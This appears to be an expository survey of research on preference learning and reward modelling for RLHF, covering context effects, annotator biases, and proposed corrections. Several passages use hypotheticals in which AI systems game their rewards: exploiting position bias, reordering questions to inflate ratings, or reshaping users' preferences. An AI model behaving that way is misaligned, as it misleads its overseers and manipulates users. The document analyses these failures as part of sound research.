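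A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why seeing an irrelevant number beforehand changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

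They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Only one possible hand could beat Alice's, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls his bet. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

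We could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she calls only when she is ahead, she probably wants the money. But this assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands and that she isn't trying to lose and calling by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. No amount of observed behaviour can establish them.

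The assumptions can be modest. If we assume that people usually pick the better response when the difference is obvious, we can rule out an annotator who usually picks the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like this, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest. They point to early work in which a flexible model of the planner starts close to ordinary noisy choice and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Their proof shows that every method of learning from people needs an assumption from outside the data, not that such learning is hopeless. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that the more valuable response is always more likely to be chosen.

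### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what a reward model learns when standard training ignores context. In their model, the value of a response depends partly on hidden context, such as who the annotator is, what day it is, or which instructions the annotator had in mind. The reward model receives only the response, so it has to combine the values from every context into one score.

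Standard preference learning provably ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count, if every pair is equally likely to appear in the data. Near-copies of a response can distort this average. The proof uses only the choice rates for each pair, so it also covers preference cycles.

The Borda count can differ from average value even with a single annotator. Suppose the annotator likes a detailed answer (A) when they have time to read it, and always finds a medium-length answer (B) and a short answer (C) fairly useful. This scenario is invented, but the values come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

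| Annotator's state | Share of the time | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Tired | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Rushed | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The annotator chooses A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent, and B over C 90 percent. The average win rates are therefore 60 percent for A, 65 percent for B and 25 percent for C. Reward training ranks B first, although A is worth more than twice as much as B on average and wins most comparisons against each of the others. The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that the annotator will choose B over A 54 percent of the time, but the true figure is 40 percent.

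B comes first because it reliably beats C, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one. This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Suppose information about grants for low-income families slightly annoys 80 percent of students, who lose 1 point each, and helps the other 20 percent, who gain 20 points each. The information is worth 3.2 points per student on average, but only 20 percent would choose to see it. But a method that gives extreme values their full weight could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

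The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the example with three answers, an annotator who wanted A to win could falsely claim to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average.

Some hidden context is harmless. If context adds independent random variation to each response's value, with the same distribution for every response, the Borda count generally ranks responses by their average value. Ordinary noise around a fixed score meets these conditions, but tiredness in the example does not, because it lowers only the value of A.

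No algorithm can always recover the average value of a response from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so they produce identical data. Asking people how much better one response is could distinguish the two populations, but only if their ratings are on a common scale.

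This framework assumes that the mix of contexts is the same for every pair, which makes it equivalent to a general random utility model. It therefore cannot represent menu effects that violate regularity.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts

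P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Another version divides the scale into ten possible scores and learns a probability for each. A wide range suggests that the response's value depends on something the model cannot see.

A developer can then choose cautiously by comparing a low percentile of each response's score. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so the cautious rule picks the refusal.

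They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. They used training data from HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The standard could at first be predicted from the prompt, so the researchers hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response.

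| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

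Caution more than halved the error rate of the ten-score model without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. But without caution, both new models did worse than the standard one. The cautious mean-and-deviation model made only nine fewer errors than the standard model, out of 187. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the test shows which responses training would favour but not how a finished chatbot would behave.

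The method did detect the hidden standard. In the mean-and-deviation model, the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when all the labels concerned helpfulness and 77 percent when they all concerned harmlessness, but only 53 percent when the labels were mixed. The researchers knew what they had hidden, so they could confirm that it caused the drop. A developer with ordinary data would see only that some responses are controversial. Those responses could be harmful or could concern a subject on which tastes differ, and the cautious rule would penalize them in either case.

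The formula also treats the ranges of A and B as independent, although the same annotator judges both responses at the same moment. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not establish when the method recovers the true range of values, and their example of two populations with identical data shows that it sometimes cannot. Later work still replaces single scores with distributions, as in the 2026 ordinal reward model whose preferences can form a cycle. Repeating questions, as Saravanan and colleagues did, is a more direct way to find out whether a wide range reflects lasting disagreement.

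### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Another way to recover a reward is to use a more accurate model of how people judge. Some of the clearest tests come from multi-step tasks where annotators compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge the quality of the agent's decisions, measured by regret, which is how much worse off the agent's actions leave it than the best possible actions would have.

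Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so the best it can do is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. It has lost 2 points and can still finish by losing only 3 more, so its regret is 0. In another clip it takes two steps away from the goal. It has also lost 2 points, but it will now lose at least 7 more, so the best total it can reach is −9 and its regret is 4. The usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time because both have a total reward of −2. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

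The choice of model also affects what the developer can learn. If we add 2 points to the reward for every step, all clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same choices. But the agent now gains 1 point per step, so its best plan is to wander forever without reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, regret-based preferences always identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, but preferences based on total reward do not always do so.

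To test the models on people, the researchers taught online workers the rules of a delivery game, with rewards described as dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most steps cost $1 or $2. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model typically gave a probability of 57 percent to a person's actual choice, compared with 54 percent for the usual model and 50 percent for a coin flip. With little training data, it also more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal play, though both models did well with more data.

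This test depends on the assumption that participants accepted the reward they had been taught and used it to judge the clips. Teaching the reward gave the researchers a known answer to check against, but it also means that the experiment measured how well people communicate a goal someone else gave them. The benefit for chatbots is also limited, because the two models usually make the same predictions when annotators compare single responses and nothing happens afterwards. The difference between the models matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

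### What people believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that annotators imagine the agent acting perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people instead consider what they think the agent can do. In one of their examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives expertly, but could be disastrous if it makes mistakes.

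Their model replaces perfect play with the behaviour that the annotator expects. Suppose a safe move earns nothing, while a risky move leads to a situation in which the right action earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. An annotator who expects perfect play values the risky move at 10. But if the trained agent will choose wrongly 60 percent of the time, the move is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. Conversely, an annotator who is too pessimistic can steer a capable agent away from a move it would have handled well.

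Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from one such misjudgment. If the annotator's estimate of an action's value is off by δ from the ideal estimate, the trained agent loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 1 point, the loss is at most 10 points. The proof assumes annotators compare single steps without noise and that the agent learns every preference exactly.

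The ideal estimate of an agent's ability is the one that leads to the best agent the developer can train from the available comparisons. This estimate isn't necessarily accurate, and an annotator may not be able to work it out. Dandekar and colleagues ran an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about the agent's ability significantly changed their preferences. In simulations with a known reward, simulated annotators who assumed the agent would play perfectly often produced worse agents.

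This context effect doesn't change the true reward. The same person could prefer the cliff road for one car and the safe road for another while wanting the same thing in both cases, to arrive quickly and alive. A developer who recorded what annotators believed about the agent could therefore explain some apparent changes in preference. Without that record, a choice of the safe road could mean either that the annotator distrusts the car or that they dislike risk.

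### Learning the shortcuts people use

When people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, some treat the number of dependents as a yes-or-no question, so that one child counts as much as four. The model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) can learn such shortcuts from an individual's choices. It first transforms each feature of a patient, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less weight to each further unit. It then combines the transformed features, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula.

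Context can enter at the first step, because one feature can change how the model treats another. For example, how much a patient's dependents count could depend on the patient's age. But the other patient's features do not affect this step, so with the Bradley–Terry formula each patient still has a fixed score. Cousins and colleagues also assume that the order of the patients doesn't matter. The model therefore relaxes assumptions about how features add up to a score but still assumes that a stable score exists.

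In kidney allocation, the model predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier models, and its learned rules were readable. Nobody knows the true reward in this task, so the model could be judged only on prediction and readability. Neither measure shows whether a rule reflects a value or a shortcut. Someone who ignores the number of children may believe that every parent deserves equal treatment, or may care about the number but want to avoid the arithmetic. The choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but showing people their own rule and asking whether they agree with it would provide evidence.

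### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer who cannot model a bias may still be able to recognise it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set the rationality coefficient for that comparison to

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

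where θ is the level of suspicion at which β equals one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

Separate coefficients can overturn a majority. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If all four choices have the same β, the biased answer gets the higher score, whatever that value is. With separate coefficients, the correct answer gets the higher score if its β is more than three times as large as the β for each biased choice. For example, if k = 10 and θ = 0.5, biased choices with D = 0.8 each get a β of 0.05 and a correct choice with D = 0.2 gets 0.95, so the one correct label outweighs the other three.

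Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to produce 29 biases, such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number seen beforehand. They paired each question's least biased answer with its most biased one and simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these labels, a small language model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 reduced this to 1.8 percent, while training with the adjusted coefficients raised it to 67.6 percent.

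| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was close to guessing. The researchers also used some correct answers to set k and θ, and to find the types of bias for which the judge's verdicts needed to be reversed.

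These results suggest that much of the useful information came from the judge. The main comparisons were with fixed or random coefficients, so they do not show whether the simulated labels added anything to the judge's verdicts. A model trained only on those verdicts would be a more informative baseline.

The method assumes that people have a true preference that matches the benchmark's least biased answer. This is reasonable for a question about probability, where an answer can be wrong whatever people think of it, but much less so for a comparison of two poems, where the judge might mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychology have shown that people reason poorly.

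### Changing the question to fit the model

A developer can also keep the preference model and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's total reward or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. To encourage judgments based on total reward, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They asked the control group for these questions "Which path do you prefer?"

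| Change | Intended basis for judgment | People (changed, control) | Answers fit the model better? | Learned reward leads to better play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Total reward | 39, 42 | Yes | Mostly |
| Show the number | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Mostly |
| Train people | Total reward | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people on a different game | Total reward | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
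| Train people on a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Change the question | Total reward | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, but could be chance | Yes |

The interventions changed how people judged, but most groups were small, and the researchers assessed the last column by comparing graphs. Developers also can't show the numbers in practice, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward.

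Training people to use total reward made their answers fit the model better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to identify the reward. Even answers that follow a model perfectly help little if the model predicts the same answers for a reward that leads to good play and one that leads to bad play. Developers therefore need a model that people can follow and that preserves the information needed to learn the reward.

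Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead, but the clearest effect was to move their answers towards the regret model.

The researchers aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. In the game, participants had already learned the true reward, so better play was a sign of success. Developers have no such check when annotators judge a chatbot's answers to moral or political questions. Asking which answer "reflects better decision-making" could help people express a view they already hold or lead them to adopt the developer's idea of a good answer.

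### Testing for a stable reward when nobody knows it

Accurately predicting new choices made under the same conditions doesn't prove that a method has recovered the true reward, because the wrong combination of values and biases may predict them equally well. A developer can learn more by testing whether one set of scores predicts choices in several contexts. Suppose rested annotators choose a long answer over a short one 80 percent of the time, and tired annotators do so 50 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, tiredness reduces the long answer's score advantage from 1.39 to 0.

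If the scores are stable and tiredness only increases the penalty for length, the same reduction should appear in other pairs with the same difference in length. For a pair in which rested annotators choose the long answer 70 percent of the time, the model predicts that tired annotators will choose it 37 percent of the time. If such predictions hold, one set of scores and one term for tiredness can explain both groups' choices. If each pair needs its own adjustment, the data give little support for a stable reward.

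Even after a successful test, the developer has to decide which context effects are errors, because the annotators' choices don't determine this. The same choices fit a model in which rested judgments are correct and tiredness is a bias, and a model in which tired annotators are right that long answers waste time.

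## Is a context effect an error or part of what a person values?

A model can predict people's choices perfectly and still be a bad training target. Suppose a writing assistant shows users two equally good drafts and controls which one comes first. Its developer rewards it according to the predicted probability that users pick draft A, and the prediction includes an accurate position term that adds 0.5 to the score of whichever draft comes first. Moving A from second place to first raises its predicted share from 38 to 62 percent, as much as improving the draft by a full point would. Training will teach the assistant to put A first, whether or not the assistant learns to write better.

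Similarly, a system that ran the invented survey about response A could raise its helpfulness rating by 30 points just by asking about helpfulness first.

Other context effects look like part of what people value. A nurse checking a prescription and a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets may both ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous. Annotators might prefer an answer that gives the nurse exact figures and one that first tells the parent how to get emergency help. A developer who treated this difference as a bias and removed it would make the system worse for both.

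### Which contexts belong to the choice?

One way to separate these cases is to ask what changes when somebody else makes the decision. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give the example of a planner who must give someone a red or green car. The colour means the same thing whoever picks the car, so the planner can learn from what the person would pick. But a condition that concerns the act of choosing changes when the planner takes over.

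Annotators compare answers placed on the left and right, but when a chatbot sends a user a single answer, that placement is gone. The user's identity, such as being a nurse or a parent, remains. By this test, position is a condition of the annotator's choice, while the asker's identity and purpose belong in the description of the task.

The same state can be a good reason for a preference in one situation and a source of error in another. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger at delivery could be a good reason to want a chocolate bar, but hunger a week earlier is not. Likewise, a user's tiredness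 may be a good reason for a shorter answer, but an annotator's tiredness is a poor guide to what an alert user needs.

The test identifies conditions that should not matter, but when choices conflict across those conditions, it cannot show which choice to follow.

### Removing the bias

Preference purification means treating such conflicts as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. Some economists would estimate how strongly the patient overweighted losses and misjudged probabilities, then recalculate the patient's preferences without those distortions. A developer who estimates a position term and sets it to zero does much the same thing.

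It can be hard to tell which choices are mistaken. In one test of the endowment effect that Infante and colleagues discuss, students selling a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Loss aversion explains the gap, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues also object that there may be no underlying preference to find. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is more prominent. They suppose he has perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, but the same feelings as before. He knows exactly how each food would affect his health and enjoyment, but this may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards the more prominent food. If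 rationality required him to have a fixed preference anyway, he might have to invent one arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing about the real Joe from it.

The objection matters for position bias because the correction always produces an answer. Suppose an annotator picks A 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 15 percent when it comes second. The model fits both rates with a position term of 1.97 and a score advantage of 0.23 for A. With the position term set to zero, it predicts that the annotator would pick A 56 percent of the time. The reward model treats this result the same way whether the annotator has a weak preference that position usually hides or no preference.

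Purification, like giving suspect labels less weight, is more convincing when there is an independent standard for what counts as an error. For example, Infante and colleagues accept that people who choose the more expensive of two tariffs for identical energy have probably made a mistake.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. It answers the charge of bad psychology by relying on structural rationality, the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. But students would be equally coherent whether they consistently valued the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, so a developer cannot tell from coherence alone which judgment to correct.

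### Keeping only choices that hold across contexts

Bernheim and Rangel rank A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any of the contexts that count. This avoids guessing at hidden preferences. If an annotator picks A over B with A in either screen position, A ranks higher. If the choice changes with position, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

Annotators are noisy, so "never" is too strict. A developer could instead rank A above B if people choose A more than half the time in both positions. With a position term of 0.5, A would then need a score advantage of more than 0.5, and every pair closer than 62 to 38 percent would stay unranked. Developers often want guidance most on these close pairs.

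An unranked pair is also different from a tie. If we correct a typo in A, the new version is better than A, but it may still be unranked against B. Scores cannot represent this, because if A and B have equal scores and the corrected version scores higher than A, it must also score higher than B. The developer could leave such pairs out of the training data, but a reward model will still score both responses.

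The strict rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. The rule implies that a person never chooses a response when one ranked above it is available. With all three available, the person could not choose any of them, which contradicts the requirement that they choose one.

This proof requires choices from every possible menu, which ordinary preference data do not include. Bernheim and Rangel give an example of someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but chooses A when all three are available. The choice from the full menu breaks the cycle, because the person has chosen A with C available. With pairs alone, the cycle remains. The guarantee also fails for the majority version, because a majority cycle can appear in both screen positions.

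The ranking becomes less complete as the developer counts more contexts, since almost any preference might reverse somewhere. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative situations. For example, someone may choose strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buy nothing when there are thirty. An economist could exclude the second choice on the grounds that thirty flavours are overwhelming. As Infante and colleagues point out, this makes the method similar to purification, because someone has to decide when a person's judgment was impaired.

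### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the target of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change with context. In their view, an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards.

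On this view, an annotator's choice is evidence about how well a response meets a standard. Appearing on the left side of a screen doesn't make an answer better, so a developer can discount the effect of position without claiming to know the annotator's true preference. But a good assistant would consider whether it is helping a nurse or a parent.

The approach gives the developer a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it does not remove order effects from the data. People's answers to "Is it honest?" can depend on what they were asked before, even though honesty is a standard and not a personal taste. People may also disagree about what a good assistant should do, and the procedure for settling that disagreement will involve its own questions, whose order may also affect the answers.

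### What are annotators supposed to do?

How to treat an inconsistent label also depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority over how the system behaves.

These roles imply different responses when a verdict flips because two responses swapped places:

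| Role | What the label should reflect | What to do about the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment | Compare it with the designers' own verdict and overrule the annotator if necessary |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | Treat it as a measurement error and check the facts |
| Evidence about a community | The range of views in the community | Balance the order and keep the percentage on each side |
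| Authority | The decision of a representative group | Fix the procedure and ask the group to decide again |

If 55 percent of a representative panel choose A when it is listed first but only 45 percent do when it is listed second, whoever sets the order decides the result. A developer could adjust the votes with a statistical model, but that would replace the panel's decision with a theory about the panel. Letting members see both orders and confirm their choice would leave the decision with them.

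Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT as aligned to their own preferences, and that they used 75 percent agreement with the researchers' judgments as a soft cutoff for hiring annotators. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. An annotator who treats nurses and parents differently could therefore fail screening in one project and provide useful information in another.

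Coyne recommends separate training procedures for separate qualities. Designers could decide on tone, annotators with relevant knowledge could check medical doses, a representative sample could report what its community finds offensive, and a panel with real authority could settle politically controversial policies. This would make each label easier to interpret. But splitting a judgment into parts can change it, and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne acknowledges this weighting problem and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle it too.

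### When the system shapes what people want

The approaches so far mostly ask how to interpret a judgment someone has already made. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) ask how an AI system should affect the preferences people form. They argue that satisfying expressed preferences cannot be enough, because a system could satisfy people by changing what they want. For example, a video service could keep recommending short, exciting clips until users lost patience with longer ones, then score well on satisfying their preferences by showing them more short clips.

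Their model treats a person's preferences and beliefs, like the outside world, as states that change over time. It separates what the AI does from how the AI presents information and asks for input. The order in which responses appear is part of presentation, so when a label depends on that order, we can also ask whether the order affects only one click or also changes what the person later wants.

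Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on a system's influence:

- It should not create too much conflict between people's immediate wants, goals, identities and values.
- People should still endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
- The system should not change preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

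The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. If d_t is the distance between them at step t, the limits are

Σ_t d_t ≤ B and d_t ≤ δ for every t

where B limits the total influence and δ limits the influence at any one step.

A baseline is hard to choose because one response always has to come first. Random order is a natural choice for two drafts, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to influence students. They do not test a system, and they leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open. A developer would need to specify all three before the proposal could be used to decide which labels to correct.

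Some of the constraints also depend on each other. A manipulative system could make people endorse its influence afterwards, so their approval would prove little without a limit on how far the system could change them. Requiring agreement from every possible set of preferences would avoid this problem. Kanwal and Tran discuss an earlier rule of this kind, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set. But inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

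### Can a trader exploit inconsistent preferences?

A common argument for removing context effects is that a trader can exploit inconsistent people, such as the student who put a higher price on the gamble he kept rejecting. Infante and colleagues suppose that Joe would pay a little extra for whichever food is more prominent. A trader could then keep rearranging the counter and charge him a cent each time he swapped between the same cake and fruit.

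Joe can avoid the loss without giving up his context-dependent choice. He could take whichever food first catches his eye, but refuse to pay for anything he has just traded away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that rational agents do not need preferences that are coherent across every situation, and can avoid exploitation without them.

The argument is even weaker when context changes the task. Someone may want a nurse to get exact figures and a parent to get emergency instructions. A trader cannot profit from these preferences through a series of swaps, because the trader cannot turn the nurse's request into the parent's. The two preferences apply to different situations, and both can stay fixed.

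However, an AI judge with position bias can be exploited even without trades, because a company that controls the order of the responses can always put its own model's response in the favoured position. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to stop interested parties from controlling irrelevant context. But it gives no reason to keep one preference over another, since Joe would be equally safe from exploitation if he always chose cake or always chose fruit.

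### Do quantum probabilities avoid sure losses?

A related argument concerns beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 20 percent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. They should be willing to sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if she is a bank teller, and to buy one for 20 cents that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller. If they do both, they lose at least 10 cents in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and none can be made against someone whose probabilities follow the classical rules.

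Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*, argue that quantum probabilities also avoid sure losses, and Huang and colleagues later repeated the claim. For any fixed set and order of questions, quantum probabilities add up in the usual way, so they avoid sure losses just as classical ones do. When the context changes, Pothos and colleagues treat "bank teller" on its own and "bank teller" after a question about feminism as two different propositions. The second ticket could then pay out when the first does not, so the loss would no longer be certain.

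The protection comes from counting the propositions separately, not from the quantum formula. Pothos and colleagues acknowledge that classical probability gives the same protection if it uses a separate set of probabilities for each context. The original judgment is still a fallacy because, as they also concede, Linda either is or is not a bank teller, and a single public record could settle both bets.

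In other cases, the context changes the event itself. Pothos and colleagues describe a baby who is on her back 10 percent of the time if nobody disturbs her. If her parents check on her at ten o'clock, she wakes and moves. The chance that she is on her front at ten and on her back at eleven, after the check, could be well above 10 percent. This does not break the conjunction rule, because "on her back at eleven after a check" and "on her back at eleven without one" are different events.

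Pothos and colleagues also tested whether people treat the Linda questions as different. They recruited 1,838 people for this and two similar scenarios, and asked how many of 100 women like Linda would be bank tellers. The typical estimate was about 9 when the question appeared alone and about 11 when it appeared with the questions about feminism. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.043). It fits their explanation, but people could also have understood the question the same way in both cases and given a biased answer. They call the result only suggestive.

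The distinction matters for honesty labels. Suppose an annotator puts the chance that a response is honest at 50 percent when asked about honesty first, and at 74 percent when asked after a question about helpfulness. Consider a bet that pays $1 if the response is honest. An annotator who sells this bet for 50 cents and buys the same bet for 74 cents loses 24 cents whether or not the response is honest. The developer could remove the inconsistency by treating "the annotator calls it honest when asked first" and "the annotator calls it honest when asked second" as separate events. Both probabilities could then be correct, but a system rewarded for the second event could still gain by changing the order of the questions without becoming more honest.
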